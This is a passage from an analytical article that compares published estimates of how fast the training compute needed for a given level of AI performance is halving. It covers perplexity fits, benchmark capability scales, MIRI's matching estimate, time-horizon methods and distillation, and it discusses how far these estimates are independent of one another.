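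For the same reason, the "90%" in the published headline is better read as the range of the middle 90% of the estimates the team chose to pool than as a confidence level in the usual sense. The bootstrap simulates the sampling of language models, but no comparable process produces the specifications, so there is no reason to expect the pooled interval to contain the true value 90% of the time.

A specification curve avoids much of this problem if researchers use it to show sensitivity and not to calculate probabilities. However, it does not give forecasters the single distribution that many of their models require. They would still have to choose weights, but they could see how those weights affect the result.

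### What to report

The checklist for papers at the NeurIPS conference asks authors to state which sources of variation their error bars cover, how they calculated them and what they assumed. It also warns against symmetric error bars that extend into impossible values. Ho and colleagues answered yes to the question about error bars, citing their bootstrap intervals and their comparison of model variants. Even so, the mislabelled interval and the unclear weights remained. A report on a halving time would be easier to check if it included:

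- the version of the paper and dataset, with like-for-like results whenever a new version changes the headline
- the preferred specification's median and interval, separate from any pooled result, at the same confidence level
- a table with the median and interval of every specification in the pool, including the growth rates
- the reason for each exclusion, and the effect of including that specification
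- the weight of each specification and the number of bootstrap draws behind it
- the number of draws with negative growth, and any rule for removing extreme values

A fair short summary of the published version would give a halving time of 6.1 months for the preferred model, with a 95% interval of 2.4 to 14.8, and 7.5 months for the 13 pooled specifications, with a 95% range of 0.9 to 24.6. It would add that the researchers doubt the gains implied by the fast end, and that the slow end depends on leaving out a specification that shows almost no progress.

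## Estimates from other data and other methods

The pooled interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months comes from one dataset of old benchmarks and one family of formulas. Researchers have also measured algorithmic progress by matching individual models, training image classifiers, combining newer benchmarks into one scale, and measuring the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Agreement between these estimates could narrow the range, but only if they don't share data and assumptions.

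### Matching later models to an earlier one

The simplest method needs no scaling law. It takes an older language model and later ones with about the same loss, and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the compute each one used against its publication date. The slope of the line gives the halving time. Ho and colleagues used this method to check their main result.

| Version | Reference model | Losses that count as a match | Halving time |
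|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | Megatron-LM | 2.87 to 3.06 | 14.9 months |
| Preprint | GPT-2 | 2.79 to 2.93 | 5.9 months |
| Preprint | Gopher | 1.87 to 2.32 | 6.9 months |
| Published | Megatron-LM | 2.87 to 3.06 | 11.7 months |
| Published | ALiBi | 1.18 to 1.34 | 16.6 months |

(All four reference models are transformers. Nvidia built Megatron-LM, and DeepMind built Gopher.)

The choice of reference model changes the estimated halving time most, by a factor of 2.5 in the preprint. The bands for Megatron-LM and GPT-2 overlap, so the two models represent almost the same level of performance, yet their halving times are 14.9 and 5.9 months. The difference is probably due to which few later models happen to fall inside each band.

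The bands are also wide in terms of compute. With the preprint's scaling exponents, the two ends of the band differ by a factor of about 13 in compute for Megatron-LM and about 5,000 for Gopher. Even with the higher exponent of Kaplan and colleagues, the factors are about 4 and 90. A later model can therefore look far more efficient just because it sits at the weak end of the band.

The published range for ALiBi cannot be on the same scale as the others, because ALiBi is also among the models that match Megatron-LM's loss of about 3. If its figures are base-10 logarithms of perplexity, they correspond to losses of 2.72 to 3.09. This range contains the whole Megatron-LM range, and the two groups share three models, so the estimates of 11.7 and 16.6 months are based on much the same evidence.

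Ho and colleagues describe the saving between 2019 and 2023 as 5-fold to 100-fold per year, which would mean a halving time of 2 to 5 months. "Per year" is probably a mistake, because the same factors over the whole four years give a halving time of 7 to 21 months, which fits their results much better.

Both published results lie inside the pooled interval, but the preferred model's 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months contains neither. Direct matching cannot confirm the data because it uses the same dataset as the main fit. However, it avoids the scaling exponents, the weakest part of the main calculation, and the published version suggests slower progress.

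### Image classifiers and game-playing systems

Measuring algorithmic progress by the compute it saves came to language models from image recognition. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown re-implemented popular open-source image classifiers and measured the compute each needed to match AlexNet, the best model of 2012. That compute fell 44-fold over the seven years to 2019, a halving time of about 15 months. They also found that a 2017 transformer could match a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute, a halving time of about 6 months. The two halving times, which cover different tasks and periods, differ by a factor of 2.5.

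In 2021, Dorner studied reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. He used published training curves for Atari games and simulated physics tasks to find how much practice the best systems needed to reach a given score. That amount halved every 5 to 18 months, depending on the domain and the score. The halving time for compute can differ if a newer method does more calculation per step of practice.

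In 2022, Erdil and Besiroglu used a formula inspired by scaling laws to estimate that the compute requirement for image recognition halved every 9 months. They attributed 25 to 70% of the improvement in performance to algorithms. Both later joined Ho and colleagues, who applied their approach to language models and estimated a halving time of 8 months. The two estimates come from different data but share a method, so any flaw in the method could affect both.

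### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many benchmarks into a single scale of capability, because individual benchmarks saturate too quickly to show long trends. They assumed that the score of model m on benchmark b is

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of the model, D_b is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α_b sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With an α_b of 2, a model one unit above that level scores 88%.

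The formula was fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit uses neither dates nor compute, so it includes no assumption about progress. The estimates are 1.60 for the original GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

To get a halving time, the team then related capability to training compute F:

C_m = k × ln F + b

The slope k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of a model's algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

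They estimated k from families of models that one developer trained with the same recipe at different sizes. This largely avoids the problem that Parker Whitfill raised about the earlier paper, because models from one recipe have equally good algorithms. The team had enough data for three families, all from Meta, with an average k of 0.168. At that slope, doubling the compute adds 0.12 units, and moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 by scale alone would take about 500 times the compute. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so

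e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The requirement fell about 6-fold a year, which is a halving time of 4.6 months.

### The slope k decides the answer

As with the simple power law, the yearly gain is what remains after subtracting the growth of compute:

ln(gain) = (yearly rise in capability)/k − (yearly growth in ln F)

With capability rising by 0.55 units a year and compute growing 5-fold a year, a k of 0.168 gives a 5.3-fold gain. The gain is 7.6-fold if k is 10% lower and 3.9-fold if it is 10% higher.

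Ho, Denain and colleagues tried several ways of estimating the slope. The table converts their yearly gains into months.

| Models used to estimate k | k | Yearly gain (95% interval) | Halving time in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× (2 to 10) | 5.2 (3.6 to 12) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× (1 to 10) | 6.0 (3.6 to about 33) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× (7 to 50) | 2.8 (2.1 to 4.3) |
| All models with known compute | 0.22 | 2.7× (1.1 to 6.5) | 8.4 (4.4 to about 90) |
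| All models, with date in the same regression | about 0.12 | 20× (7 to 40) | 2.8 (2.3 to 4.3) |

(The 1× for LLaMA 2 appears to be a rounded 1.3×, which is why the halving time has an upper bound. The k in the last row follows from the other coefficients.)

The team gives a range of 1 to 50 times a year for its main estimate, a 6-fold gain. That range runs from the lowest bound among the three families to the highest, so it is not a confidence interval around the estimate. The fast half of the range comes entirely from LLaMA 3.1, whose low slope the team finds suspicious but has no strong reason to exclude. The other two families give halving times of 5 to 6 months.

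The last two rows of the table use nearly the same data but treat the date differently. A line fitted to models of all dates includes some of the algorithmic gains in the effect of compute, so k is too high and progress looks too slow. Adding the date to the regression nearly halves k, but makes it hard again to separate the effects of date and compute. The resulting estimates of progress differ by a factor of three, even though the interval for k in the simpler fit is only 0.19 to 0.24.

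The estimate also depends on which models count as the frontier. If the frontier consists of the models with the highest b at each date, instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rises from 6 times a year to 9 times, a halving time of 3.8 months. This choice favours models whose training compute analysts have underestimated, because such models seem to have unusually good algorithms.

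### Checks with capability and compute buckets

The team also tried direct matching on the new scale. In each capability band 0.3 units wide, they found the first model with known compute, then each later model that used less compute than any before it. They fitted a line if at least three models qualified. Yearly efficiency gains in ten bands ranged from 2 to 400 times, with a median of 10, or a halving time of 3.6 months. The gain was 3 times a year in the band from 0.9 to 1.2 and 400 times in the band from 1.2 to 1.5.

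A band of 0.3 units is as wide as a year of algorithmic progress. If k is 0.168, models at opposite ends of the band differ 6-fold in compute even if their algorithms are equally good. With only a few models per line, this difference alone could produce much of the scatter.

A second check held training compute roughly fixed instead of capability. The team grouped models within a factor of √2 of a chosen amount of compute and measured how fast the best capability in each group rose. Across 19 such buckets, it rose by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of 0.4, compared with the 0.3 implied by the main estimate. Each bucket spans a factor of two in compute, which is worth only 0.12 units of capability, so the buckets are narrower than the capability bands and their median deserves more trust. Converting that median to a halving time again requires k, and with k = 0.168 the result is about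 3.5 months.

Such lines can imply absurd rates of progress when the window is short. GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If that trend continued for a year, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. The team gives this example as a warning and considers the checks less reliable than its main method.

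### The cheapest model at each level

MIRI's estimate that the training compute needed falls 60-fold a year comes from a similar matching exercise. Its Technical Governance Team combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks from the company Artificial Analysis. For each level of the index, the team picked out the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model that had done so, and fitted a line through them. The average of the slopes, using weights that the analyst chose by judgment, is 1.76 factors of ten a year, or a halving time of 2 months.

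The average slope depends heavily on the weights. According to the discussion of MIRI's post, the slopes at index levels 30, 35 and 40 are 1.22, 1.41 and 1.22, which correspond to gains of 16 to 26 times a year and halving times of 2.6 to 3 months. Other levels must have much steeper slopes to bring the average up to 1.76. Steep values also raise the average for the capability bands of Ho, Denain and colleagues. Their median gain is 10 times a year, but averaging the logarithms gives 15, because two bands have gains of 300 and 400.

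The estimate is faster than the others partly because it tracks the least compute needed to match a level that someone has already reached, while the 6-fold estimate tracks models at the frontier. A developer who is catching up can train on the outputs of a stronger model, a technique called distillation. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with about 3% of its training compute. That 3% does not include the compute used to train BERT.

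If the early models on one of MIRI's lines did not use distillation, the models two years later did, and distillation saved as much compute as it did for DistilBERT, then distillation would contribute about 0.76 factors of ten a year. Subtracting it would lower the estimate from 60 to about 10 times a year and lengthen the halving time from 2 to 3.6 months. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that putting distilled models back into their data lowered their estimate slightly, from 6 to 5 times a year. That result is weak evidence about MIRI's estimate, because distilled models are rarely the most capable of their time but may often need the least compute to reach an older level of capability.

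One participant in the discussion of MIRI's post considers the estimate too high for further reasons. Newer models are more likely to have had training aimed at benchmarks, to have seen the test questions, and to have had reasoning training. The effect of training aimed at benchmarks may be modest. Ho, Denain and colleagues compared benchmarks that leading laboratories report with ones they do not, and estimated that capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported ones. This difference is equivalent to about a factor of two in compute and could easily be due to chance. The same participant thinks that 3 times a year is too low a rate for catching up, because estimates based on pre-training ignore distillation and post-training.

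### Estimates from the length of tasks

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the system completes with a 50% success rate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that time horizons doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses this trend to estimate algorithmic progress, by dividing the growth of the time horizon by its sensitivity to compute and then subtracting the growth of physical compute.

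One estimate is that the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency grows by 1.265 a year, with a 95% interval of 0.667 to 3.614. Efficiency therefore multiplies by about 3.5 each year, which gives a halving time of 6.6 months with an interval of 2.3 to 12.5 months. Unlike the 8-month estimate, this one includes the training that follows pre-training, and its measure of performance is closer to useful work than perplexity is.

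The weak point is the estimate of how sensitive the time horizon is to compute. The team put this elasticity at 0.454, so doubling the compute lengthens the time horizon by 37%. The estimate comes from only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The team inferred Qwen's time horizons from benchmark scores. It measured Llama's on METR's tasks, but less carefully than METR normally does.

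The table shows how much the result changes, assuming that the time horizon doubles every 7 months and physical compute grows 3.9-fold a year. Together, these assumptions reproduce the team's estimate.

| Change | Yearly gain | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5× | 6.6 months |
| Elasticity 10% lower | 4.7× | 5.3 months |
| Elasticity 10% higher | 2.8× | 8.1 months |
| Time horizon doubles every 4 months | 25× | 2.6 months |

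The last row reflects a possible speed-up to a 4-month doubling that METR's researchers identified in 2024. If physical compute grew no faster, the choice between the whole period and the years since 2024 would matter more than any plausible error in the elasticity. The speed-up could then mean that algorithms now improve much faster, but only if the elasticity is the same for recent reasoning models as for the two families, which nobody has shown.

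Whitfill and colleagues also found signs that the elasticity falls as compute grows. Part of the decline disappeared when they corrected for Meta having trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of text. If the rest is real, frontier models have a lower elasticity than the small models in the sample. More of the growth in time horizons would then be due to algorithms, and the halving time would be shorter than 6.6 months.

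They assume that algorithms improve because developers spend compute on experiments, so the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute. If that growth rate fell by half, a halving time of 6.6 months would become about 13 months.

### Estimates and ranges from 2026

Ho's February essay also compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI released in 2025. The two used about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores much higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Ho uses the relationship between compute and MMLU scores among other GPT models to estimate a gain of 2 to 5 times a year, or a halving time of 5 to 12 months. Two models on one benchmark are weak evidence, but the comparison does not require a frontier or band.

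Laboratory experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated to 2023 budgets, give a halving time of 11 months. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* also examines the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on web text as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The target and the hardware never change, so there is no need to separate the effects of better methods and bigger budgets. But the contest measures time rather than operations, so it also rewards code that keeps the chips busier. Gundlach notes that the contest misses gains that appear only at scale, and that contestants tune their methods to the benchmark.

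Documents for policymakers repeat parts of these results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a gain of roughly 2 to 6 times a year, or a halving time of 4.6 to 12 months, to a 2024 study. This closely matches the interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months in the preprint by Ho and colleagues, but the published version gives 2 to 22 months. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, gives 3 to 60 times a year, or 2 to 7.6 months. Its slow end is about Ho and colleagues' central estimate of 8 months and its fast end is MIRI's, so the range leaves out the slower half of the uncertainty around Ho and colleagues' estimate.

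### Prices as a parallel

Price trends also depend on method. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the price per token at equal performance fell more than 10-fold between April 2023 and March 2025, so it halved in less than 7 months. The fall was uneven across tasks. It also reflects cheaper chips, competition between sellers and more efficient use of trained models, so the price's halving time is not a halving time for training compute. The length of the window can change the direction of a price trend. In a hypothetical example, the price per token falls steadily by a factor of 10 over two years, and in the second year new models start using 20 times as many tokens per task. The cost of a task then falls by 68% in the first year but doubles over the two years.

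### Which estimates are independent

The table puts the compute estimates in months.

| Estimate | Evidence | Halving time | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, preprint | Perplexity, 2012–2023 | 8.4 | 4.5 to 14.3 (95%) |
| Published version, pooled | Perplexity, 2012–2023 | 7.5 | 1.7 to 22.5 (90%) |
| Direct matching, preprint | Perplexity | 5.9, 6.9 and 14.9 | |
| Direct matching, published version | Perplexity | 11.7 and 16.6 | |
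| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers | about 15 | |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers | 9 | |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main estimate | 38 benchmarks | 4.6 | 2.1 to about 33 (three families) |
| The same, capability bands | 38 benchmarks | 3.6 | 1.4 to 12 (ten bands) |
| MIRI | Intelligence Index | 2.0 | 2.6 to 3.0 at three levels |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons | 6.6 | 2.3 to 12.5 (95%) |
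| Gundlach and colleagues | Training experiments | 11 | 9 to 15 (exponent gap ±25%) |

(Dorner's 5 to 18 months are not in the table because they measure practice, not compute.)

The first four rows use the same collection of language models. The estimates from newer benchmarks and time horizons all rely on Epoch AI's figures for training compute, which are themselves estimates. If those figures show compute growing 5-fold a year when it actually grew 4-fold, all of these halving times are too long. For the 38 benchmarks, the simple calculation with a k of 0.168 would give 4.4 months instead of 5.0. Whitfill and colleagues also use the Llama 3.1 family, as do Ho, Denain and colleagues, who distrust its slope. Whitfill and colleagues include Qwen 2.5 because they see minimal distillation in it, while Ho, Denain and colleagues use it only in the test that allows distilled models.

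The perplexity fits, the time horizons and the training experiments are the most nearly independent of one another, since each measures performance differently and has its own source for the effect of compute. Hernandez and Brown's experiments are independent of all three but concern images. Estimates from different kinds of evidence can also agree by chance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists halving times of 8 months from the perplexity fits, 6 months from a guess by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 7½ months from an analysis of prices for open models.

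If the pooled 7.5 months and the 6.6 months from time horizons were independent measurements of one quantity, with errors that are normal in the logarithm, they could be averaged with each weighted by its precision. A rough calculation on that basis gives about 6.8 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 14. That is almost as narrow as the preprint's interval, but the data can't support the assumptions behind it. One measurement covers pre-training from 2012 to 2023 and the other covers all training from 2019 to 2025, so the true rates may differ. Both also assume that better algorithms multiply compute by the same factor in small and large training runs, which the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues contradict. Averaging would make the interval look narrower without removing this shared error.
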